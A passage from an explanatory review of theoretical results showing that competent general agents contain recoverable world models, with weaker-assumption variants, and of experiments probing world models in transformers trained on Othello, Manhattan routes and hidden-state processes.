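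For an event that happens once in a hundred attempts, the general formula allows an error twice as large as the probability. The recovered model would probably leave the event out. A goal of depth 50 has room for 24 attempts, and there is a 79 per cent chance that the event won't happen in any of them. A good agent therefore commits to "at most 0" straight away, and the outsider estimates the probability as zero. An agent that believed the event to be impossible would make the same choice.

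The outsider also can't conclude from an estimate of zero that an event is impossible. With δ = 0.04 and 24 attempts, an agent could make the same choices for any event with a probability below about 3 per cent. Even with a perfect agent, the outsider needs goals with 69 attempts to distinguish a 1 per cent event from an impossible one, because only then is the event more likely than not to happen at least once. Those goals have a depth of 139. For an event with a probability of one in a million, the depth would be about 1.4 million.

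An agent may know about rare events, but the theorem doesn't require it to. Richens and colleagues hope that people can recover world models from capable agents and use them to check whether the agents' plans are safe. Such a check would be least reliable for improbable accidents. The theorem also doesn't cover irreversible accidents, because it assumes that the agent can always return to any earlier state.

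### The experiment

To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random actions, with ten agents for each amount of experience. They then queried the agents on goals of depth 10 to 600.

They used a simpler algorithm with weaker guarantees, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. For the sticky door, ten openings in a row have a probability of 2.8 per cent, two failures in a row 9 per cent, and three failures 2.7 per cent. A good agent offered ten openings or k failures will therefore switch to the openings when k reaches 3. The algorithm takes the halfway point between 2 and 3 and solves P¹⁰ = (1−P)²·⁵, which gives an estimate of 0.72 for P, the probability that the door opens.

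More experience made the recovered models more accurate. For goals of depth 50, the mean error fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents with 10,000. For each amount of experience, Richens and colleagues estimated the greatest depth at which the agent's mean regret was no more than 0.04. The error fell roughly as one over the square root of this depth, so agents that could handle goals four times as deep had about half the error.

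Every trained agent failed completely on some goals at every depth. Its failure rate in the theorem's sense was therefore 1, so the formula gave no guarantee for it. The algorithm still recovered a fairly accurate model, which suggests that average competence may be enough in practice.

But the experiment provides little evidence about whether competent agents must have world models, because Richens and colleagues built these agents to learn one. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used those estimates to answer the algorithm's questions. The algorithm saw only the answers, so this was a fair test of the recovery method. Testing whether world models are necessary would require agents that learned what to do without building an explicit model.

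Nearly all the remaining error seems to have come from the agents' own learning. With 100 combinations of state and action, 10,000 steps allow about a hundred observations of each. Estimating a probability of 20 per cent by counting a hundred observations gives an average error of about 0.03, and the error in the recovered models levelled off at 0.031 as the goals became deeper. The error also roughly halved when the number of steps quadrupled, as counting errors do: at a depth of 600, it was 0.104 after 1,000 steps and 0.049 after 4,000. The square-root relationship with depth may therefore partly reflect how these agents learned.

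### Agents that look one step ahead

For n = 1 the formula divides by zero, so it allows any error. This could mean that agents with short-term goals don't need a world model, or only that the proof is too weak to show that they do. Richens and colleagues answered this question with a second theorem, which shows that no procedure can narrow down any transition probability from the choices of an agent that is optimal for every goal it must achieve with its next action.

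Suppose a panel has a red button and a green one, and an agent presses red when its goal is to light a lamp at the next step. If the agent is optimal, red must be at least as likely as green to light the lamp. The probabilities could be 90 and 10 per cent, 51 and 50, or 1 and 1. They could be tied at any value from 0 to 100 per cent, so the outsider learns how the buttons compare but not how likely either is to work. A goal with several attempts reveals more, because the agent has to compare the unknown probability with a number the outsider has chosen.

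An agent with only one goal can reveal little about its environment through its actions, even if it plans far ahead. *How much information does an optimal policy contain*, an informal account of a mathematical paper, calculates how much an outsider who knows nothing about an environment would learn from seeing an optimal policy for it. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible, where the reward depends on the state and isn't the same in every state. The number of bits the outsider would learn is the number of states multiplied by log₂ of the number of actions.

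In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits, because the policy identifies only the best of five actions in each state. The environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so the outsider learns much less than one bit about each on average. This is true whatever the reward is for and whenever it comes.

This result differs from Richens and colleagues' first theorem mainly in breadth. An outsider can get a new answer from a general agent for every goal they can think of, but only one set of answers from an agent with one goal. An assistant that can follow many different instructions is therefore a better candidate for having a recoverable world model than a machine that does one job extremely well.

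### How much the premise already contains

If an agent meets the theorem's standard of competence, a world model follows, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that training will produce such an agent. The standard is also severe, because an agent that always fails on one goal has δ = 1 even if it is nearly perfect on all the others. Nobody could check an agent against every goal of depth 50 from every starting state, and testing a sample of goals would establish only its average performance.

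One might also object that the premise nearly states the conclusion. To choose between "at most six times in ten" and "more than six times", an agent has to know roughly how likely the event is. An agent that is good at all such goals is therefore good at answering questions about probabilities, so it is less surprising that an outsider can extract those probabilities from it. The account of optimal policies makes a milder version of this objection, describing reward maximisation as a more conventional goal in AI theory and noting that the general-agents theorem requires the agent to make each transition many times.

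Richens and colleagues have a partial answer. Their proof needs only a small set of either-or goals, about as many for each transition as there are attempts, and they expect many other sets of simple tasks to work equally well. The simpler algorithm in their experiment uses a different set. But they haven't shown that the tasks people give to AI systems form such a set, which a prediction about real systems would require. A delivery robot told to bring a parcel, for example, seldom needs to distinguish a door that sticks three times in ten from one that sticks four times in ten.

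They also argue that competence is a better starting point than a model, because people can measure competence. Several theories in psychology and neuroscience assume that people and animals have internal models. The theorem supports this assumption, at least for creatures able to achieve many goals that take many steps.

### Having the information and using it

Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy determines the transition probabilities. They state that this doesn't show that the agent uses a world model to plan, or anything deeper about what the agent knows. For example, if the giant lookup table from the agent-structure problem listed the right action for every goal and every history, it would satisfy the theorem's premise, and an outsider could recover a world model from it even though the table never plans.

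A policy can determine a fact without the agent having that fact available. For example, the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, but people who know the rules still don't know whether White can. Here the outsider needs only a few questions to recover each probability, so the information is much easier to extract than the answer about chess, even if nothing in the agent stores it as a list of probabilities.

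The conference version of the paper, published in July 2025, was called *General agents need world models*. The newer title, *General agents contain world models*, is closer to what Richens and colleagues prove. A neural network's activations produce its policy, so they must contain the same information in some form. Researchers who search the activations for a world model therefore have reason to expect one in any sufficiently competent network, but the theorem doesn't specify where it is or what format it takes.

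The method can also miss knowledge that an agent has. An agent with an excellent model of its environment might plan badly and choose the wrong alternatives, so the recovered model would be worse than the agent's own. Methods that examine the activations directly might succeed in such a case.

Savage's theorem also derives an agent's beliefs from its choices, but those beliefs may be unrelated to the environment. Richens and colleagues point out that one can fit beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random. Their own theorem recovers the true probabilities because its premise compares the agent's success with what is actually achievable in the environment.

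The theorem also has a version about the agent's own beliefs. If an agent has a world model, right or wrong, and its choices would give it low regret if that model were true, the algorithm recovers that model with the same error bounds. This version assumes the agent has a model, so it can't show that the agent must have one. But it offers a way to find out what an agent believes without requiring its preferences to be as orderly as Savage's theorem does.

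On their conference poster, Richens and colleagues draw a much bolder conclusion about how to build AI. They say there is "No model-free path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and that researchers should concentrate on learning good world models. Model-free systems learn directly which actions work, while others learn an explicit model and plan with it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks defended the model-free approach in 1991 with the slogan that the world is its own best model.

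The theorem implies that developers can't use a model-free method to avoid the difficulty of learning how an environment works, because any agent that becomes competent enough will have acquired that information anyway. If nobody can learn to predict an environment, nobody can train an agent to reliably achieve long and varied goals in it. Model-free training might still be the easiest way to acquire the information. The theorem doesn't compare training methods, and it applies to any agent that satisfies its premise, including a model-free one.

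### Adapting to a changed environment

The agents in the 2025 theorem face new goals in an environment that stays the same. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied agents that have to cope with changes in the environment itself. Researchers already knew that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after such a change. They proved the converse, that if an agent's regret stays low across a large enough set of changes, one can work out an approximate causal model from its policies, and an exact one if the agent is optimal.

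*Summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains that the theorem represents the world as a causal Bayesian network. This is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. One variable is the agent's decision and another is its utility. The outsider alters how the environment works in various ways and sees which policy the agent adopts after each change.

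A causal model contains more than a table of transition probabilities. Suppose an agent looks after a water pump whose indicator light is always on when the pump is running and off when it isn't. From the transition probabilities, the agent can learn how often each action leads to "pump running, light on", which is enough to plan for any goal involving the pump or the light. It can't learn from them whether the pump makes the light come on or the light somehow makes the pump run, because both would produce the same probabilities.

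The difference matters if someone removes the bulb. An agent that knows the pump controls the light will carry on as before, but one that thinks the light controls the pump would expect the pump to stop and might waste the day on repairs. Richens and colleagues use an abstract version of this case to argue that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

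Transition probabilities include some causal information, because they describe the effects of the agent's own actions at the next step. Richens and colleagues leave open how much causal knowledge an agent needs to satisfy their 2025 premise. In the pump example, it doesn't need to know which of two simultaneous events causes the other. An agent could therefore pass every test of new goals in its usual environment and still be unprepared for a missing bulb.

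## World-model results under weaker assumptions

Richens and colleagues' theorem covers an agent that never acts at random, always sees which state it is in, and does nearly as well as possible on every goal up to a given depth. Real AI systems rarely meet all these conditions. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and agents that work on computers or in homes see only a fraction of their environment. In 2026 several researchers proved versions of the theorem with weaker conditions, but they usually had to accept a less accurate model or add a new condition.

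### Agents that act partly at random

An outsider learned how often the sticky door opens by watching the robot's first move, which committed it to "at most k openings" or "more than k". If the robot sometimes picks its first move at random, the outsider has to ask the same question many times to see which move is more common. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Santiago Cifuentes proved that the value of k at which the more common move changes still gives an estimate of the probability that the door opens.

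The proof needs the failure rate δ to be below one half. A robot that tosses a fair coin to choose between the two alternatives succeeds half the time, so its regret is at most one half, even compared with a robot that always succeeds. Its choices carry no information about the door, so a theorem that allowed a failure rate of one half could not guarantee that a world model can be recovered from an agent's choices.

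If the robot makes N attempts and P is the true probability, the error is at most

√(2P(1−P)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln(2(1−δ)/(1−2δ)).

For 24 attempts, a failure rate of 0.04 and a probability of one half, this comes to 0.19, compared with 0.10 for an agent that never acts at random. Cifuentes finds this reasonable, because randomness can often substitute for understanding. For example, a quick randomised test for whether a number is prime relies on well-known facts about arithmetic, while the efficient test without randomness needs deeper mathematics. His theorem implies that a competent agent must still learn something about its environment, even if it acts at random.

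### Agents that cannot see everything

The same error limit holds if the robot sees only part of its environment, or nothing at all. The robot has unlimited time, so if it wanders at random it will eventually push the door as many times as the goal requires. A blind robot can therefore achieve these goals as often as a sighted one, provided that its first move is right. To choose that move, it has to know how often the door opens.

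Cifuentes points out that the robot can then achieve a goal without knowing it has done so, because the goals are about the true state of the environment. If the goals were about what the robot observes, and every state looked the same, an optimal robot would need no knowledge of the environment, and an outsider could recover none from it. The result might also fail if the robot were penalized for taking too long. Developers sometimes score agents on things the agents can't see, such as hidden tests of their code, but they seldom allow unlimited time.

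In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav recover a model of what the agent will observe in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an environment whose state is partly hidden. They assume that each episode ends with a reset to the start. Resets help because situations that look the same may have different pasts, so an outsider who wants to repeat a test has to recreate the history that led up to it.

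Recreating a history exactly can take a very long time. A history of 20 observations, each with a one-half chance of occurring, takes about a million resets on average. Goyal and Yadav show that the outsider can instead accept any history that leaves nearly the same beliefs about the hidden state. This adds a small, bounded error and reduces testing exponentially. The assumption that the outsider can reset the system suits software agents in test environments, which people can restart at will, better than it suits robots.

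### Goals with only two alternatives

Richens and colleagues' proof uses a small set of goals, but each goal is complicated. For example, writing "at most seven openings in ten pushes, or more than seven" in the theorem's formal language requires listing all 1,024 sequences of openings and failures that ten pushes can produce. Cifuentes proved that goals with two sequences are enough. These goals resemble the ones in Richens and colleagues' experiment, where the agent chose between a run of successes and a run of failures. With them, the error falls roughly like (log N)/N, faster than in the original theorem.

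Suppose a perfect robot has to choose between aiming for 24 openings in a row and aiming for a run of failures. For the sticky door, the probability is 0.019 per cent for 24 openings, 0.022 per cent for seven failures and 0.007 per cent for eight. The robot will therefore prefer seven failures to 24 openings, and 24 openings to eight failures. From these two choices, the outsider can work out that the door opens between 68.2 and 70.2 per cent of the time. For goals of the same depth, the original formula allows an error of about nine percentage points.

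But the robot has to choose correctly between two goals that it would achieve about once in 5,000 tries. Regret is measured as a fraction of the best achievable success rate, so preferring the 24 openings to seven failures has a regret of 12 per cent, although nobody watching the robot would notice the difference. The theorem requires fewer and simpler goals, but it still requires competence that ordinary tasks hardly test.

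### Average performance and the betting argument

Richens and colleagues' theorem guaranteed nothing about any agent in their experiment, because every agent failed completely on some goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) considers an agent's average performance across goals instead of its worst. It treats each either-or goal as a bet and measures how much the agent loses by choosing wrongly.

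Suppose exactly one side of a bet will win. The better side wins with probability p, which is at least one half, and the agent backs the worse side with probability w. Its chance of success is

(1−w)p + w(1−p) = p − w(2p−1).

The best possible chance is p, so the regret is

δ = w × (2p−1)/p.

The fraction (2p−1)/p is the stake, the share of the best success rate that an agent gives up if it always chooses wrongly. If the better side wins 80 per cent of the time, the stake is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. An agent that chooses wrongly 10 per cent of the time succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so its regret is 1 − 0.74/0.8 = 0.075, which is 10 per cent of the stake.

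Low regret therefore limits wrong choices only when the stake is large. If the better side wins 51 per cent of the time, the stake is about 0.04, and an agent could choose wrongly every time with very little regret.

The same reasoning works for averages. Suppose an agent's average regret is 0.03, and half of its bets have a side that wins at least 80 per cent of the time. Those bets have an average regret of at most 0.06, even if all the regret comes from them. Dividing 0.06 by their smallest stake, 0.75, shows that the agent chooses wrongly on them at most 8 per cent of the time. Nayebi's argument works for agents that randomize their choices, because w is already a probability.

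The argument gives an approximate model of the environment when applied to goals like those about the sticky door. The outsider adds up how often the agent chooses "more than k" across all values of k, makes a small correction, and divides by the number of attempts. Nayebi proves an upper limit on the error averaged over all transitions, but it is much looser than the original theorem's. With 24 attempts and an average regret of 0.04, the limit is over a third for probabilities near one half. Part of it depends on the average regret and doesn't shrink as the goals become deeper, whereas in the original theorem depth could make up for a high failure rate.

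An agent can also have low average regret without knowing anything about its environment. Suppose an environment has 20 states and each action leads to one of five equally likely states, so three quarters of all conceivable transitions never happen. An agent that knows none of this could always bet that a transition will happen at most k times in 24 attempts. This bet is right for every impossible transition, and for the others whenever k is at least 5, so the agent's average regret is about 0.036. The outsider would recover a model that gives every transition a probability of zero. The model's average error is only 0.05, which is consistent with the theorem, but nobody could use it to plan.

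Nayebi also shows that even an exact model of this kind leaves some causal questions open. For example, two machines might each have two buttons and a lamp, and pressing either button flips a hidden coin. In the first machine, the lamp lights on heads whichever button was pressed. In the second, it lights on heads for the left button and on tails for the right. In both machines, each button lights the lamp half the time, so the transition probabilities are identical. But if you press the left button and the lamp lights, pressing the right button instead would also have lit it in the first machine but not in the second. An agent can be perfect at every goal in the theorem without knowing which machine it has.

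### Bets that hide the odds

Nayebi's other theorems are about agents that can't see the whole state. In each test, the agent bets on whether a given series of actions will lead to one of a given set of observations. Placing the bet doesn't affect the environment. These theorems assume a minimum share of clear-cut bets in each direction, so an agent that always gives the same answer has noticeable regret.

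By the betting argument, an agent with low average regret will usually choose the right side of clear-cut tests, but its choices may not reveal the probabilities. Suppose that a sealed box contains either a red ball or a blue one. The ball is red with probability 0.6 in one environment and 0.9 in another. Opening the box shows the colour, which never changes. An optimal agent bets on red in both environments and also answers every other test the same way in both, so its choices don't show an outsider which environment it is in. Nayebi proves this for a general version of the example, so hidden state blocks recovering a model from simple bets.

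To fix this, he lets the agent choose between betting on the event and taking a lottery with a known chance of winning. The house-and-car construction in von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof measures utilities in a similar way. If the lotteries have winning chances of 5, 15 and so on up to 95 per cent, an optimal agent prefers the bet on red to six of them in the first environment and to nine in the second. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of δ̄, the average squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

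For a perfect agent and ten lotteries, this means a typical error of at most 0.05. With an average regret of 0.04, the limit rises to 0.29. Nayebi suggests people could apply the method to advanced AI agents in open-ended settings, because it makes no assumptions about how the environment changes. But they would have to repeat it for every test and every history, and an agent with small regrets could still give quite inaccurate answers.

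### What an agent has to remember

Nayebi's memory theorem shows why an agent with a limited view may need to remember things. Suppose a robot sees the same closed door whether or not someone locked it an hour ago, and must bet on whether it will open. The door opens 20 per cent of the time if someone locked it and 80 per cent of the time if nobody did. If the robot's memory is the same in both cases, it must bet on "open" equally often in both. Betting on "open" more often makes it choose the worse bet more often in the first case and less often in the second, so its two probabilities of choosing the worse bet always add up to 1. The worse bet wins 20 per cent of the time instead of 80, which is a regret of 0.75 when measured as a fraction of the better bet's chance of winning. The robot's average regret over the two cases is therefore 0.375, however it bets.

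If such pairs of histories and bets make up a tenth of the evaluation, the robot's average regret is at least 0.0375. An agent with lower average regret must remember more about what happened to the door. Unlike the result about recovering probabilities, this one is directly about what the agent stores, although it doesn't specify the format.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a similar result for agents that aren't told which of several environments they are in. In Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem, the agent's policy could depend directly on how someone had altered the environment, whereas here the agent has to work this out from experience. If two environments require different actions in the same state, and the agent does almost as well in each as the best agent for that environment, then when it reaches that state its memory must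 tend to differ between the two environments.

Experiments tested the idea in ForkWorld, a simulated corridor that ends in a fork. The agent has to reach either the upper or the lower end, and in half of the episodes the up and down controls are swapped. Nothing in the corridor shows whether they are swapped, so the agent has to try a control and see what happens. These were the success rates after 5,000 episodes of training, with eight runs for each design:

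| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| Sees its last few states and actions | 88% |
| Recurrent network, which keeps a running memory | 75–78% |
| No memory, but told which version it is in | 100% |
| Recurrent network, told which version it is in | 78% |

The agent without memory could have succeeded half the time by always picking one direction, so its score of 19 per cent is partly a failure of training. The recurrent network's problems weren't all due to missing information either, because it scored no better than 78 per cent even when told the answer.

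Yamin and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to identify the version from the agents' internal activations at the fork. On the first visit it did no better than chance. On later visits it was at least 97 per cent accurate for the agents that had to rely on memory, but still at chance for the agent without memory.

This is good evidence that the agents stored what they needed, but it doesn't quite test the theorem. The theorem compares an agent with one that knows the version from the start and so never needs a second visit to the fork. No agent can know which way the controls work on its first visit, so every agent will lose too much in at least one version to satisfy the theorem's condition.

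Yamin and colleagues' second theorem shows that a model of the environment's local dynamics can be read from the agent's memory, but it needs a much stronger assumption. The memory must be good enough to estimate the values of extra goals, each chosen so that its value equals the expected result of a one-step prediction. A memory that supports those estimates is already close to being a predictive model. In ForkWorld, a decoder using one recurrent network's memory predicted the next position at the fork with an error of 17 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for always guessing the most common result.

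### Modules and matching memories

Nayebi also concludes that if the evaluation divides into separate blocks of tests, such as tests about doors and tests about the weather, an agent with low regret must store the distinctions that each block needs. He calls this informational modularity. The result requires every block to make up a definite share of the evaluation and to contain clear-cut bets that distinguish histories. If a block makes up only 1 per cent of the tests, an agent with an average regret of 0.01 could still be completely confused about it. The result doesn't show that the network stores information for different blocks in different places, which is what engineers usually mean by a module.

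A related result shows that if conditions can change without warning and reverse the best answer to the same question, the agent's memory must track which condition holds. Nayebi compares the memory variables that do this with emotions and bodily drives, but makes no claim about subjective experience. The comparison goes well beyond the proof, since a single stored bit would satisfy the theorem if there were only two conditions.

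He also proves that two agents with different designs will arrive at equivalent memories if:

- both have regret that falls to zero on the same evaluation
- neither stores any distinction that the clear-cut bets don't require
- whenever two histories differ in which clear-cut bets they call for, the evaluation includes a bet on which they require opposite confident answers.

Each memory state of one agent then corresponds to exactly one memory state of the other, at least for the histories in the evaluation. The condition that rules out unnecessary distinctions resembles Wentworth's assumption that a regulator stores as little as possible, and it is just as hard to justify for trained networks. The states also match only up to relabelling, so one agent could store the temperature as a number and the other as a code that no simple probe would decipher.

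Nayebi accepts that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent will distinguish between situations that its goals never test. He also describes these features as inevitable consequences of competence and expects them in AI systems of every architecture, but that follows only if the systems' tasks resemble the bets he analyzes.

### Competence on some tasks only

An agent that handles only some tasks may still have a model of the part of the world those tasks involve. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind using affordances, the actions that will have their intended effect in a given state. For a robot, picking up a block is an affordance when its hand is next to the block and nothing is on top of the block.

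Their agent never acts at random, and it may fail badly on some tasks. They measure regret as the plain difference between the best success rate and the agent's own, without dividing by the best. The chance that this regret exceeds ζ on a random task of depth up to n must be less than δ. The outsider can then recover approximate transition probabilities for the afforded actions. The error has a typical size of

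φ = ½√((1+ζ)/(n(1−ζ))),

and if δ is below one half, the probability of a much larger error falls exponentially with n. For n = 50, ζ = 0.04 and δ = 0.01, φ is 0.07, and there is at most a 2 per cent chance that the error exceeds 0.12.

This assumes that failing one task makes the agent no more likely to fail another, but real mistakes tend to cluster. A robot that is wrong about a door will probably answer most questions about that door incorrectly, so asking more of them won't help the outsider.

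A partial model can also make planning much faster. If a task's only solution is a sequence of five actions, and each step has 20 possible actions, random search needs about 3.2 million tries on average. If only four actions are worth considering, it needs about 1,000. But if those four omit a necessary action, the search will never succeed. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore give the omitted actions a small probability, which their method adjusts automatically. They prove that the adjustment multiplies the number of tries by at most about 35 for a five-action sequence.

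Their experiment with language models tests this second idea. In a simulator, a robot arm had to move coloured blocks close together. A language model predicted the result of each action, and a simple search program used the predictions to choose actions. In one version, the program considered any action. In another, the language model first listed the possible actions, following rules in its prompt such as that a block can move only if nothing is on top of it. In a third, a program supplied a correct list. The table gives averages over four runs with three blocks.

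| Actions considered | Simulations needed to find a reward | Calls to the language model | Steps to finish the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | None found in 4 | 40 | Not finished in 10 |
| Language model's list | 2.75 | 43.25 | 5 |
| Correct list | 2.5 | 15.75 | 2 |

Using the language model's own list made the search more successful but did not reduce computation, since the model also had to write the list. With five blocks, the average reward when the robot acted was 1.56 with the list and 0.79 without it. With seven blocks, it was 0.21 with the list and −0.84 without it, although the results with the list varied widely between runs.

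These results suggest that restricting a language model to relevant predictions makes it more useful for planning. They are not evidence for the theorem, because the researchers used the language model as a world model from the start and wrote the rules for what was possible themselves, rather than recovering a model from a competent agent's choices.

### A single goal

An agent that only ever collects one kind of reward is the opposite extreme from a general agent. The amount its optimal policy reveals about the environment doesn't depend on what the reward is for. With 20 states and five actions, for example, that amount is 46 bits.

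If nothing is known about the environment, every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely. With two states and two actions, there are four policies, because the agent can choose either action in each state. Swapping the effects of the two actions in one state changes which policy is best. Every environment has a counterpart of this kind, so each policy is best in a quarter of all environments, apart from a vanishingly small share with ties. Learning which policy is best therefore rules out three quarters of the possible environments, which gives two bits of information about the environment.

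This works whether the agent adds up its reward over a fixed period, averages it over unlimited time, or gives less weight to later rewards. It fails if the goal mentions actions, as with "go to the kitchen and press the left button", because swapping the buttons then changes the goal. The calculation also requires the policy to be exactly optimal. A policy performs well in more environments than it is optimal in, so knowing only that an agent performs well at its one task would reveal even less about its environment.

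## What language models have learned about the worlds they are trained on

The theorems concern agents that achieve goals, whereas pretraining only rewards a network for predicting what comes next, so none of them shows that a language model contains a world model. To find out what a network learns from prediction alone, researchers have trained networks on sequences from worlds simple enough to check, such as board games, street maps and planetary orbits. The results seem to conflict, partly because the studies define "world model" differently.

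### Three meanings of "world model"

A program given a planet's past positions might have a state representation, which encodes the planet's current position and speed in a form that an outsider can read off. It might have a forward model, which predicts where the planet would be next month if a rocket nudged it today. Or it might contain the law of gravity, a compact rule that also applies to tides and falling apples. Richens and colleagues' theorem is about forward models. A program can track where a planet is without being able to predict the effect of a nudge, and it can predict orbits without containing a law that applies to anything else.

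Researchers apply the term even more loosely than this, to learned simulators and video generators, as Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. Zhu adds that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a model of the world, and treats policies and forward models as two kinds of prediction about the same data. For example, a language model may train on a record of someone typing commands into a computer. Predicting the next command is practice at choosing actions, and predicting the computer's reply is practice at forward modelling. Ordinary text could therefore teach both without being designed to.

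### A board inside a network

In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and those discs change colour. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict the next move from the moves so far. The training data did not include the board or the rules. One network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on most of a collection of about 140,000 championship games.

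The network trained on random games chose an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship network and 93.29 per cent for an untrained one. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02 per cent.

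They then trained probes to read the board from the networks' activations, classifying each square as black, white or empty. A small nonlinear probe misclassified as few as 1.7 per cent of squares for the random-game network and 9.4 per cent for the championship network, compared with about 25 per cent for an untrained network.

A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so Li and colleagues also changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 cases, the network wrongly included or omitted an average of 0.12 moves, compared with about 2.68 if its predictions had ignored the change. The intervention also worked on boards that no legal game could produce. This is strong evidence that the network represents the board state and uses that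 representation to predict moves.

Linear probes had error rates above 20 per cent in the original study. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that linear probes can recover the board if they classify discs as the current player's or the opponent's, rather than by colour. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises later work as showing that the network first updates its record of the board and then works out the legal moves. Other researchers have described the same network as a "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules of thumb. Both descriptions may be right, since a large collection of local rules could keep an accurate record of a board.

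### Routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks trained only on directions had learned a street map of Manhattan. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north, east, east". One network trained on the shortest routes between real taxi pickup and drop-off points, another on routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and a third on random walks through the streets.

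The networks seemed to have learned the city's layout. Between 96 and 99 per cent of their routes for new trips were valid, and 97 per cent of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. Nearly every next turn they predicted was legal.

Vafa and colleagues show that nearly perfect next-move predictions can be weak evidence of a world model. For example, suppose players drop discs into a board with seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, until it is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board. They also prove that a predictor that allows exactly the legal next moves after every possible sequence has recovered the whole set of rules, but a predictor that makes a few errors can be far from recovering them.

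Their own tests therefore look further ahead. The first compares two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. Any continuation valid after one is valid after the other, so the network should accept the same turns after both. The networks trained on shortest routes, traffic routes and random walks passed this test for 10, 5 and 50 per cent of the states tested, respectively. The second test checks whether a network identifies turns that are possible from one place but not another. The shortest-route and traffic-route networks found 20 and 24 per cent of these differences, and the random-walk network found essentially all of them.

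The first test is strict. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations after one route and failed the network if it gave any turn less than a 1 per cent chance after the other route. If continuations averaged 40 turns and disagreements were independent, a network that disagreed on about one turn in 1,700 would fail half the time. A network with a nearly correct map could therefore score 50 per cent.

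Two other results are harder to explain away. When Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, they had to include streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. Real routes with the same share of random errors gave a map much closer to Manhattan. Vafa and colleagues also added detours by replacing some of the network's turns with valid turns that it had ranked last, while keeping the destination reachable. They replaced moves by Li and colleagues' Othello networks in the same way.

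| Training data | Current state a probe decodes correctly | Next move legal | Whole route or game valid with 10% of moves replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi: shortest routes | 91% | nearly 100% | 6% |
| Taxi: shortest routes in simulated traffic | 92% | nearly 100% | 4% |
| Taxi: random walks | 99% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| Othello: championship games | 91% | 95% | 1% |
| Othello: random games | 98% | 99.99% | 99% |

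A probe could read the state fairly well from every network in the table, but only the two trained on random moves could handle detours. The championship network produced entirely legal games when no detours were imposed, probably because its own moves led only to familiar kinds of position.

The networks differ in size and amount of training data, as well as in the variety of that data. The taxi network trained on random walks had 1.5 billion parameters and 4.7 billion tokens of training data, while the one trained on shortest routes had 89 million parameters and 120 million tokens. Size isn't the main reason for the difference in performance, because the traffic network also had 1.5 billion parameters and did as badly as the small taxi network. The amount of data could still matter, especially in Othello, where there were more than a hundred times as many random games as championship games.

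A more likely explanation is that a driver who always takes the shortest route never ends up on the wrong street, so training on such routes doesn't penalise a network for wrong predictions about what to do there. The mopping robot's training likewise never corrected how it treated polished floors.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

An Othello player can work out the whole board from the list of moves. Usually, though, a predictor sees only clues to a hidden state, so the best it can do is track how likely each state is. Its belief state is the set of probabilities it should assign to those states, given everything it has seen.

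For example, a machine might print 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1, and keep repeating this pattern. A reader who starts at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random digit is next. Another who sees "10" can't tell whether the 0 was the random digit or the start of a new cycle. Both should give 0 and 1 equal chances of coming next. But if the next digit is 0, the first reader has seen "010" and knows that another 0 follows, while the second has seen "100" and knows that a 1 follows. A predictor that treated "01" and "10" alike because they give the same odds for the next digit would therefore predict the digit after that less accurately.

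Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers keep such distinctions. One of their processes generates two random digits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An ideal reader can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next digit. They trained a network on this process and fitted a linear map from its activations to the correct belief states. Distances between the recovered belief states closely matched distances between the correct ones (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-digit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept information that it didn't need to predict the next digit but would need later.

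In a second process, the correct belief states form a fractal pattern inside a triangle, and the same pattern appeared in the network's activations. The pattern in the activations emerged gradually during training. It disappeared when Shai and colleagues shuffled the belief states among the sequences, so the fitting method had not created it.

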